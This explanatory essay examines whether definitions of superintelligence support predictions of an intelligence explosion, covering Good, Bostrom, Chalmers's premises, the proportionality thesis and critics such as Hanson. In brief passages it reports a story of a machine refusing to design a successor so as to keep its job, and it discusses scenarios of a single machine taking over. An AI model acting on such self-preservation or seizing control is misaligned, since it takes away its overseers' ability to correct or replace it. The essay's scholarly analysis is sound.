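# How reliable are predictions about superintelligence drawn from its definition alone?

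## What is superintelligence, and what can a definition tell us about it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the early 1960s, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the term "superintelligence" by the late 1990s.

Good had no such machine to study, so he reasoned from the concept. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. This is an argument from the definition, because it predicts something about superintelligence from the meaning of the term, with few or no observations among its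 premises. Other writers have reasoned in a similar way about what a superintelligence could do and what goals it would have. What such reasoning can establish depends partly on which of several definitions it starts from.

### The competing definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If "all" is taken literally, no machine can meet this definition. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can far surpass people at it.

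Later definitions were less strict. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required superiority to humans in "practically every field", and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, in "virtually all domains of interest". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead distinguished three levels: "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is far more intelligent than any human.

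| Term | Year | Tasks covered | Margin over people | Can a group qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far above any one person | The definition covers only machines |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | 1998 | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | Much smarter than the best human brains | Companies and the scientific community do not |
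| AI+ | 2010 | Intelligence overall, on one assumed scale | Above the most intelligent human | Left open |
| AI++ | 2010 | Intelligence overall, on one assumed scale | As far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse | Left open |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly above humans | Yes, as a "collective superintelligence" |

These differences affect what one can predict. In 1998 Bostrom listed general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence beats the best human brains, so a superintelligence was wise by definition. In the 2014 book he describes a huge, well-coordinated organisation that solves intellectual problems of almost every kind, gets a few of the most important questions wrong, and collapses. It could still count as a collective superintelligence. The change in definition alone made it an open question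 whether a superintelligence would be wise.

Definitions also differ on whether a copy of an ordinary human mind would be superintelligent if it ran on a computer a million times faster than a brain, with no other improvement. Bostrom's book recognises a "speed superintelligence", which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* describe as doing what a human does but faster. Chalmers assumes that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so the fast copy ranks no higher than the original on his ladder. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to his commentators, he grants that greater speed and greater numbers might by themselves produce something very close to AI++. He does not treat the disagreement as deep, and is content to leave it to stipulation which improvements count as "intelligence".

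### What follows from a definition

All these definitions are stipulative. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a term, whereas a stipulative definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, imparts a meaning to the term. Good could hardly be mistaken about what "ultraintelligent machine" means, since he had just chosen the meaning himself. This protection from error has a drawback, which is easiest to see in a simpler example.

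Suppose a locksmith defines a perfect lock as one that nobody can open without its key. If your front door has a perfect lock, it follows that a burglar without the key cannot open the lock, and neither can you if you lose yours. You can work this out without examining any locks. But it does not follow that anyone has made a perfect lock or ever will, that one would work with pins rather than magnets, or that your house is safe, since a burglar can break a window.

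The locksmith might try to fix this by redefining a perfect lock as one that keeps every burglar out of the house. The safety of the house then follows from the definition, but the lock would also have to stop burglars from coming in through the windows, and it is much less likely that anyone can make such a lock. Similarly, an author can add wisdom, or the power to get things done in the world, to the definition of superintelligence. The matching prediction then follows from the definition, but the doubt about the prediction becomes doubt about whether anything will ever meet the definition.

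"Nobody can open a perfect lock without its key" is a definitional claim. It is true because of what its words mean, so it would be true even if no perfect locks existed. Under the locksmith's original definition, "A perfect lock will keep burglars out of this house" is a substantive claim. Somebody could understand every word of it and still be wrong about whether it is true, so it needs evidence or further argument.

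A priori knowledge comes from reasoning alone, while empirical knowledge comes from observation. Definitional claims are a priori, but so are mathematical theorems, which can take centuries to prove and can surprise the people who prove them. A priori reasoning about superintelligence can therefore do more than spell out what the word means. Some researchers have tried to give such reasoning a more precise starting point, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence. But a theorem applies to a physical machine only if the machine satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and checking that requires observation.

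A definition of superintelligence therefore gives us conditional statements. For example, if something is superintelligent in Good's sense, it outperforms any person at chip design. This is true by definition, whether or not a superintelligence ever exists.

The statement is also weaker than it looks, because Good compares the machine with one person at a time. According to Bostrom, a new chip in the late 1990s took about 400 engineers. A machine that far surpasses each of them might not surpass all 400 working together. That depends on how large its advantage is and how well the engineers combine their efforts.

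We also can't predict from a definition when superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had been built by then, but that didn't make Good's definition wrong, because it didn't include a date.

Definitions can settle only the order in which kinds of AI arrive, not the dates. Any system that qualifies as AI++ also qualifies as AI+, so AI++ cannot arrive before AI+. Each field that an author adds to the list a system must master can delay the first qualifying system, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

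### Intelligence by results

One can define intelligence by how a system works inside or by what it achieves. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig divide definitions of AI into those about thinking and those about acting, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. The definitions of superintelligence in the table are about acting. These performance definitions set a level of achievement and leave the inner workings open. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and that it might or might not be conscious.

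The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci doubted that such terms had enough content to reason with. He was exasperated by a talk in New York where Chalmers presented his argument before the paper appeared. He complained that Chalmers had declined to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant, which he considered a serious fault in a philosophy talk. He also complained that intelligence is hard to analyze as a concept, let alone measure.

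Pigliucci also objected to the qualification "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attaches to each step. A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create more intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a lack of motive. He thought the qualification reduced the whole argument to "X is true, unless something proves it false".

The published paper answers much of this criticism. It includes the definitions that Pigliucci found missing, and it limits defeaters to cases in which a system has the capacity to build a more intelligent one but something prevents it from doing so. If the system never had that capacity, its failure can't be attributed to a defeater, and the argument is wrong. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry in some cases, such as a shortage of resources. Richard Brown, who had attended the same talk, added in *The Singularity, Again* that Pigliucci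 had misread the argument as an extrapolation from the growth of computing power.

The complaint has more force when applied to intelligence itself. The comparison with a mouse makes sense only if a single scale runs from mice through the smartest people and beyond. Chalmers assumes such a scale for simplicity, but whether one exists is a substantive question.

For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces. He had in mind philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

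The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, and that this is enough to make the conclusion important.

This seems reasonable, but someone who defines superintelligence by its outputs cannot then use the definition to infer anything about how it works inside. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, lists advantages that machines would have over brains. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and each new copy of a program can start with everything its predecessors knew. These are claims about digital technology, and a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, which the 1998 definition allows, might have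 neither advantage. So anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will copy itself onto thousands of computers needs a premise about how people will build it.

Good defined his machine by its performance and argued separately about how it would be built. He thought it "fairly probable" that the first one would contain an artificial neural network with a vast number of parts working at once. He based this on estimates of the brain's neurons and connections, compared with the likely speed of future computers, and he acknowledged that reliable components might make so much parallel working unnecessary. He was less cautious about the intelligence explosion, which he drew from the definition alone in a single sentence and said would "unquestionably" follow.

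### Marking the premises

Arguments that use the words "by definition" often have unstated premises. Good, for example, cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". But the definition requires only that the machine can outthink Keynes. Keynes's value also depended on people taking his advice, so a brilliant machine that nobody consults might be worth very little.

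A simple way to find such premises is to list everything the argument needs, including what its author left unsaid, and mark each premise as definitional, mathematical or empirical. The reader can then look for the premise that, if false, would leave the prediction unsupported even though the definition stayed the same.

Bostrom's 2009 essay offers a compact example. Once people have invented superintelligence, he argues, they need never invent anything else, because a superintelligence is by definition a far better inventor than they are. Spelled out, the argument needs something like this:

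1. A superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. (Definitional.)
2. Inventing is a significant cognitive domain. (Definitional, or close to it.)
3. The superintelligence can obtain what inventing requires besides thought, such as laboratories, materials and time for experiments. (Empirical.)
4. It has enough capacity to cover everything that people want invented. (Empirical.)
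5. It invents what people need and lets them have the results. (Empirical.)

The definitional premises establish only that the machine would be a better inventor than humans. The prediction that human inventors could stop work also depends on the empirical premises, and it fails if any of them fails. A forecast that human inventing will become unnecessary needs another empirical premise, that somebody will build a superintelligence.

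Good's earlier version of the sentence included a condition close to the last premise on the list. He wrote that the machine is the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The 2009 essay leaves out this condition, although Bostrom quotes it in full in the 2014 book.

Chalmers marks many of the steps in his argument as definitional or substantive, and an exchange with the computer scientist Drew McDermott shows why this helps. Chalmers defined a series of ever more intelligent machines in which each exceeds its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, so enough steps will pass any finite level. McDermott objected that a series of improving machines need not lead to superintelligence, because each gain could be much smaller than the one before and the total could approach a limit. His mathematics is correct,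 but a series with such shrinking gains is not a counterexample because it does not fit Chalmers's definition.

Chalmers pointed this out, and conceded in the same passage that one can still question whether each machine in the series will be followed by another that is so much better. The definition rules out shrinking gains within the series, but gains could still shrink in practice, and then at some point the next machine in the series would never be built.

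## Does Good's definition imply an intelligence explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long. The first defines an ultraintelligent machine, and the third is his remark about the last invention that people need to make. In the second, Good points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He adds that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

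The claim about design follows from the definition, or very nearly. A machine that far surpasses every human designer can design better machines than any human designer can. Chalmers spells out why those machines would also be better than the machine itself. If people designed it, it can't be better than the best machine that people can design, whereas its own designs can be. (Strictly, this works only if one person could have designed it, since a large team might produce a machine that is a better designer than each member of the team but not better than the whole team.)

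An intelligence explosion requires machines to design better machines many times over. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that Good leaves this repetition implicit. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine, M1, designs a better machine, M2. For the process to continue, M2 must design a machine better than itself. M1 designed M2, so unless M1 could have designed something better, M2 must be a better designer than M1. Good's definition can't guarantee this, because it compares machines only with people, and both machines far surpass people. M2 might be better than M1 at physics, medicine and chess but no better at designing machines.

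The last part of Good's claim, that human intelligence would be left far behind, is true even if M1 never designs anything, because M1 must far surpass human intelligence to count as ultraintelligent. So the beginning and end of his sentence follow from the definition, but the intelligence explosion in the middle does not.

Good is more cautious at the end of the paper, where he introduces his conclusions, including the intelligence explosion, as "primarily the opinions of the writer".

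### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers reformulated the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version uses three levels: AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and AI++ (superintelligence).

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters. (The equivalence premise.)
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters. (The extension premise.)
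3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters. (The amplification premise.)

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses people, so it corresponds to the amplification premise. The other two premises are about how we might get such a machine.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that a system with those patterns would be AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. These are mostly claims about brains and natural history, and he treats them as open to doubt. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary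 argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves extremely rarely, anyone who wonders about its origins will live somewhere it did evolve. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce.

To support the extension premise, Chalmers defines an "extendible method" as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, it follows from this definition that people will soon be able to produce AI+. Chalmers still has to show that the method behind the first AI will be extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation is only a more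 accurate copy of the same brain. Chalmers expects machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming to be extendible. He thinks brain simulation isn't extendible but would help people find a method that is.

Good needed a premise of this kind too. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if somebody could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. This is a guess about engineering costs, which he did not claim to derive from his definition.

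### From each machine to the next

The amplification premise needs an argument that covers every step of the explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI(1) and its creator AI(0), and uses δ (delta) for the difference in their intelligence. He defines each later system, AI(*n*+1), as one that is created by AI(*n*) and is at least δ more intelligent than AI(*n*).

| Claim | How Chalmers classes it |
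|---|---|
| If there is AI+, there is an AI(1) | Definitional |
| AI(*n*) is the work of AI(*n*−1) and is at least δ more intelligent | Definitional |
| Absent defeaters, AI(*n*) uses its capacity to create intelligent systems | Definitional |
| If AI(*n*) is at least δ more intelligent than AI(*n*−1), it can create a system at least δ more intelligent than any that AI(*n*−1) can create | Substantive |
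| Enough steps of at least δ will reach AI++ | No label, but he says it depends on how one measures intelligence |

AI(*n*) is at least δ more intelligent than AI(*n*−1), so by the substantive claim it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything AI(*n*−1) can create. AI(*n*−1) can create AI(*n*), so AI(*n*) can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters, it will do so. That system is AI(*n*+1), and the same reasoning applies to it. This is a mathematical induction, in which one proves that something holds for the first number in a series and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

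Chalmers calls the assumption behind the substantive claim a "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His formal version makes this precise. Write *I*(*x*) for the intelligence of a system *x*, and *D*(*x*) for the intelligence of the most intelligent system that *x* can design. The thesis is that whenever *a* is more intelligent than *b*,

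*D*(*a*) / *D*(*b*) ≥ *I*(*a*) / *I*(*b*).

Suppose people create an AI, AI(1), with *r* times their intelligence, where *r* is greater than 1. By the thesis, AI(1) can design systems at least *r* times as intelligent as the best that people can design. The best that people can design is at least as intelligent as AI(1), since they designed AI(1). So AI(1) can design an AI(2) with at least *r* times its own intelligence, or *r*² times that of people. If each system designs the next in the same way, AI(*n*) can have at least *r*ⁿ times the intelligence of people. Since *r* is greater than 1, *r*ⁿ eventually exceeds any given level as *n* increases.

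This derivation doesn't use Good's definition. It requires only that people can create something more intelligent than themselves and that the proportionality thesis holds from there on. Chalmers notes that the series could in principle even start below the human level, with a system that is much less intelligent than people overall but can design systems more intelligent than itself, though he finds it unclear whether any such systems exist. If one did, and the thesis held for it and its successors, the explosion could start before anybody had built an ultraintelligent machine. If the thesis failed, an ultraintelligent machine might exist without an explosion following.

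### How fast the gains shrink

A simple example shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine designs a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and every later generation also gains 10%. These small gains compound, so that after 49 generations the increase is more than 100-fold, which Chalmers suggests as an example of what superintelligence might require.

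Chalmers gives gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on as an example of diminishing returns. In this series, the third machine is only 5% more intelligent than the second, rather than 10% as in the steady series. The proportionality thesis already fails at this step, because a designer that is 10% better has produced an improvement only half as large as the one before. The machines' intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting level.

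The table also includes one of the cases in between, in which each percentage gain is 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on).

| Generations | Steady 10% gains | Each gain 1% smaller | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.49 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 65 | 490 | 102 | 1.21 |
| Eventual limit | None | About 17,300 | 1.21 |

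All three series fit Good's definition, because each begins with a machine that far surpasses people and every machine designs a better one, without end. But when each gain is half the one before, no one would call the result an explosion.

The middle column shows that the proportionality thesis is stronger than it needs to be. The gains shrink from the start and the total has a limit, but the machines still become 100 times as intelligent within 65 generations. Chalmers allows for this with weaker versions of his argument, in which the thesis need not hold for all possible systems or continue to infinity. They require only that some class of systems, which people can build, keeps producing successors in the same class, each better by at least a fixed percentage, until they reach superintelligence. In the middle column that percentage could be 5%, since every gain in the first 65 generations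 is larger.

We can't learn from the meaning of "ultraintelligent" whether real gains would resemble any of these columns. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles, but he finds the proportionality thesis somewhat plausible because small differences in intelligence between people seem to make large differences to what they design. He suggests that Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. A 10% increase in intelligence might therefore improve the next generation by much more than 10%.

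The example supports the idea that returns can be large around the human level. It is less useful for later generations, because a comparison of two people isn't evidence about two machines that are both far more intelligent than Turing. Turing's computer was also not a more intelligent designer than Turing, so the example isn't a step in the series.

Chalmers mentions two other ways in which the series could stop. There might be an upper limit on intelligence not far above us, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to it so recently. Or the machines might get stuck at a design that no small change improves, like a climber on top of a small hill who has to go down before going higher. He replies that there are a great many ways to vary a design, and that an intelligent designer can recognise a promising but distant design and go straight to it, which he calls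 "hill-leaping". This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the gains would be.

### The choice of scale

These calculations assume that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Suppose a machine scores 10 on some measure of intelligence and each successor scores 10% higher than the last. After 49 generations the score is about 1,067, more than 100 times the original. On a second measure, the base-10 logarithm of that score, the first machine scores 1 and each generation adds about 0.04. This score grows steadily, reaching only about 3 after 49 generations and taking 2,392 generations to increase 100-fold. The machines have the same abilities whichever measure is used, so whether their intelligence explodes depends on the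 choice of measure.

A similar choice arises with computer chess. Ord explains that Elo ratings, which measure the strength of programs and players, are logarithms of a more basic measure based on the odds that one player beats another. People sometimes say that chess programs have improved only linearly, because their Elo ratings have risen by roughly the same amount each year. It is also correct to say that the programs have improved exponentially, as measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

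Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and requiring superintelligence to be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, so that enough steps will always reach it. But the multiple has to be large enough on the chosen measure that a machine at that level would be far more intelligent than people in the ordinary sense.

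This prevents anyone from creating or abolishing an explosion by changing the scale used to measure intelligence. But our intuitions about intelligence come from people and animals, and the argument needs them to work for machines far more intelligent than either. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's conclusions but says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Hutter doubts that people could follow an explosion to its end. The machines would soon work too fast for people to understand, and because maximally compressed information looks like random noise, their activity might eventually look like noise too. If so, people could not use intuition to measure the intelligence of the later generations.

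Ord shows that many changes of scale don't affect whether a score goes to infinity by a certain date. If it would, then so would its logarithm and any other score that is unbounded whenever the original is. But an intelligence explosion in Good's or Chalmers's sense doesn't require infinite intelligence, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. Whether growth is faster than exponential, which is closer to what most people mean by an explosion, does depend on the scale. An infinite score can also be less impressive than it sounds, since a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when its accuracy on the tasks being measured reaches 100%.

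Economists who model AI progress run into the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the level of technology "has no natural units", and tests for an explosion using ratios that can be estimated without choosing units.

A more unusual measure can reverse Good's conclusion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) presents a measure by which, under certain assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent machine on its own. One assumption is that the designer knows the new machine's code and knows that that machine's mathematical beliefs are true. According to the paper, machines might avoid this limit by collaborating. Chalmers could object that this measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but that is a judgement about which measure is right, and Good's definition can't settle it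 because it doesn't mention a measure.

### What "absent defeaters" excludes

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as wars, accidents and shortages, and motivational ones, where those who could build the next machine don't want to or somebody stops them.

A machine might be able to design a better one but choose not to. Good had come across a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

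Chalmers says that the qualification doesn't make his conclusion trivial, because a defeater only stops a system from using a capacity that it has. Suppose engineers build AI(5) and give it plenty of money, chips and electricity, and it works hard on a successor for fifty years but never produces anything better. This would be a counterexample to the argument, because no defeater was present. If a government had switched AI(5) off after a week, the shutdown would have been a defeater, and we would have learned nothing about whether the argument was right.

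The conclusion therefore has some content, but it is much weaker than a forecast. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we probably live in a simulation, and that its creators would destroy us before we built anything intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers disputed some of the details, but Prinz also mentioned more ordinary ways we might destroy ourselves, such as disease and weapons. Chalmers replied that he was content with the limited conclusion that, absent defeaters, there will be a singularity (his usual word for an intelligence explosion). So his argument could be sound even if we were certain that no explosion would ever happen.

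Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, and Hutter agrees, though he doesn't think them very likely. People might ban the research, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors is not in their interests. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they thought the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because this would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A single AI+ system that is strongly motivated to create better ones might also be enough to set off the explosion, but if it was not the first AI+ system, others might be able to stop it.

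Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature end when they run out of some resource, though he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Computing power is another possible limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' argument that more thinking can't make up for a lack of computing power, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments.

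Suppose AI(5) has excellent ideas for a successor but would need more chips than exist to test them. We could say that it has the capacity to design AI(6) but a shortage prevents it, or that it lacks the capacity, in which case the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers says the blurry line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters more to someone who wants to test the thesis, since its defenders could blame almost any slowdown on a shortage.

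### Two objections and Chalmers's replies

Besides his objection about shrinking gains, Drew McDermott argued that an intelligence explosion depends on extendible methods, and that no method can be extended forever.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had confused two premises of the argument. Chalmers uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and a small improvement is enough for that step. He doesn't expect any single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++, and thinks that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. This answers the objection as McDermott put it. But the claim that these systems will keep finding good enough methods is close to the proportionality thesis, so it needs the same evidence.

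McDermott also doubted that AI++ was possible. Chalmers had no proof that it was, but he thought it would be surprising if human intelligence were close to the maximum. Even if it were, he argued, speed and numbers could produce much of the same effect. He imagined a being that could accomplish in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project accomplished in five years. He suggested that it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. This would change the world greatly, but the change would come from faster computers and more copies, so it wouldn't require the proportionality thesis to be true.

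The economist Robin Hanson made almost the opposite complaint in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012). He accepted that vastly greater mental capacities were likely within centuries, but said that this followed from extrapolating historical trends, including the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. If so, Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be of much interest, and his argument for it was unnecessary.

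Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored how soon the change was supposed to come. Three points per decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Economic and cultural growth might do more. But Hanson had said that civilisation took about 100,000 years to make a gain of that size, and Chalmers saw no argument that the next one would take only centuries.

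Hanson did have historical evidence. Hutter reports his estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. After another such jump, it could double every month or even every week. But two jumps are weak evidence for a third. In Hutter's account, the rise of superhuman intelligence would also be the cause of the third jump, so we can't use the pattern to predict superintelligence without an argument like Chalmers's.

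Chalmers's reply makes the conclusion depend on its timing, which the induction doesn't specify. To get "soon after", he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. If each generation takes two years and adds 10% to intelligence, 49 generations take 98 years. Chalmers also describes a case in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and works twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 take less than four years. But the designer of the last machine would have to work about 280 trillion times as fast as the designer of the first. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop such a process at some point.

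In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson replied that "soon" means little until we know what else is speeding up. He imagined the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000, with every other social process speeding up too. Each generation would then have roughly as much power as the one before it, and the two could settle their conflicts much as parents and children do now. Hanson thought Chalmers was really worried about a sudden takeover by a single machine, and should either say so or explain why a gradual change would be just as dangerous. The induction fits both scenarios because it doesn't specify how long a generation takes or whether the rest of the world keeps up.

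Chalmers counted seven outright sceptics among those who wrote the 26 commentaries, and thought that only three of them, including McDermott, had engaged with his argument in detail. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might largely depend on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad concluded that Chalmers's evidence shows at most that the thesis holds at some points in time, whereas an explosion requires it to keep holding.

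## Is intelligence a single thing that could explode?

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that Good's argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. In the version Chalmers wrote out, a superteacher is someone we train to teach better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. A "teaching explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave today's education far behind.

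Hanson had already written his own parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a blog post in the online collection *Our Future*. In it, someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of how to make things better. He uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits, and the theory itself. After several rounds he is so much better than everyone else that he can win any election or war. He ends up ruling the world, so it seems very important that the first person to find the theory is nice.

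### What the parodies show

Hardly anyone expects either of these explosions. Both parodies keep roughly the form of Good's argument and change its subject. In each, something is good at an activity that includes producing better versions of itself, and the improvements are supposed to continue until they transform the world. If that form were enough to establish an intelligence explosion, it would also establish a teaching explosion. So the case for an intelligence explosion must depend on something about machines beyond the form of the argument.

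The missing premise is the proportionality thesis. Suppose a teacher is 10% better than her colleagues, and her pupils become teachers who are 3% better than her colleagues. She has improved education, but her pupils are worse teachers than she is, so there is no explosion. Chalmers doubts that the thesis holds for teaching even in ordinary cases. He suggests that in extraordinary cases the brain's limited capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable. He also doubts that we can train a superteacher.

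A parody can't show that the thesis fails for machines, because once we add the thesis as an explicit premise, the argument might be sound for machines but unsound for teachers.

Defenders of Good's argument can point out that machines differ from pupils in relevant ways. Every pupil has a brain of roughly the same size and spends decades learning what earlier generations already knew. Engineers can copy a trained program thousands of times, run it on faster chips and give its successor a much larger network. They can also edit the program directly, although with a neural network they often don't know which of its billions of numbers to change. These differences remove some of the obstacles to a teaching explosion, but they don't establish how much better each new machine would be than the last.

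Hanson replied to a similar list of digital advantages in a post about Bostrom's 2014 book. He wrote that all software has these advantages, so they don't explain why one project would pull far ahead of the rest. He was arguing against the idea, sometimes called "foom", that a single small project could take over the world within weeks. His reply is a good argument against that idea, but not against an explosion in which software everywhere improves together.

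Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, raised a different objection, that Chalmers's argument proves too much. If it were right, he said, the singularity would already exist. He relied on Bostrom's simulation argument, which is roughly that superintelligent beings could simulate so many people that most people who ever live would be simulated, and we are probably among them. In that case our creators are already superintelligent.

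This is less damaging than it sounds. The simulation argument needs extra premises about how many people such beings would simulate and whether we should regard ourselves as typical. Its conclusion also isn't plainly false, whereas the prediction of a teaching explosion seems to be. Chalmers has some sympathy for the argument and mainly disputed Prinz's prediction that our creators would destroy us. He expects most simulations to run unobserved, as when scientists today leave a program running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. If the creators can stop anything from leaking out of a simulation, they have little reason to fear what happens inside it.

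### One ability or many

Hanson's parody rests on his claim that when we call a person, company or machine intelligent, we mean that it is good at many mental tasks that matter to it. He argues that it does these tasks with many separate mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He thinks it is very hard to improve many different abilities together, except by removing something that impairs them all. For example, if a person is drugged so heavily that they can hardly think, stopping the drug will improve nearly all their mental abilities at once.

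In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson expects minds to improve gradually, as cities do. One analysis valued the land around New York at about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because people want to be near the other people there. Anyone who could design a much better city on another patch of land could make a fortune, and each improvement would attract more people and make further improvements more valuable. Yet we don't worry that a genius with a theory of cities will take over the world, because cities work well when many details are right, and nobody understands those details well enough to redesign them all at once.

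He also imagines someone in the year 1000 who hears that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square until everyone bows down. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places.

These comparisons are persuasive if an artificial mind is a collection of separately built parts. But Hanson wrote before the first large language models, which developers train as a single network on an enormous range of text. Making the network larger and training it on more text has improved its knowledge, mathematics and programming together, which suggests that developers can improve many abilities at once. Doing so is very expensive, however, so it gives little support to the idea that a small project could quickly pull ahead after a sudden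 insight.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers had anticipated the objection that intelligence might not be a single thing, and he restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version uses two capacities, *G* and *H*, either of which can be quite specific. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that people can create systems with more *G* than they have themselves, and that the proportionality thesis holds with *G* in place of intelligence. *H* is a capacity we care about.

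Absent defeaters, *G* will then explode, by the same induction as before. Whether *H* explodes too depends on how closely *G* tracks it. Write *G*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) for how much of each capacity a system *x* has. Chalmers defines two kinds of tracking:

- *G* strictly tracks *H* if, whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), *H*(*a*) / *H*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).
- *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, there is a level of *G* beyond which every system exceeds that level of *H*.

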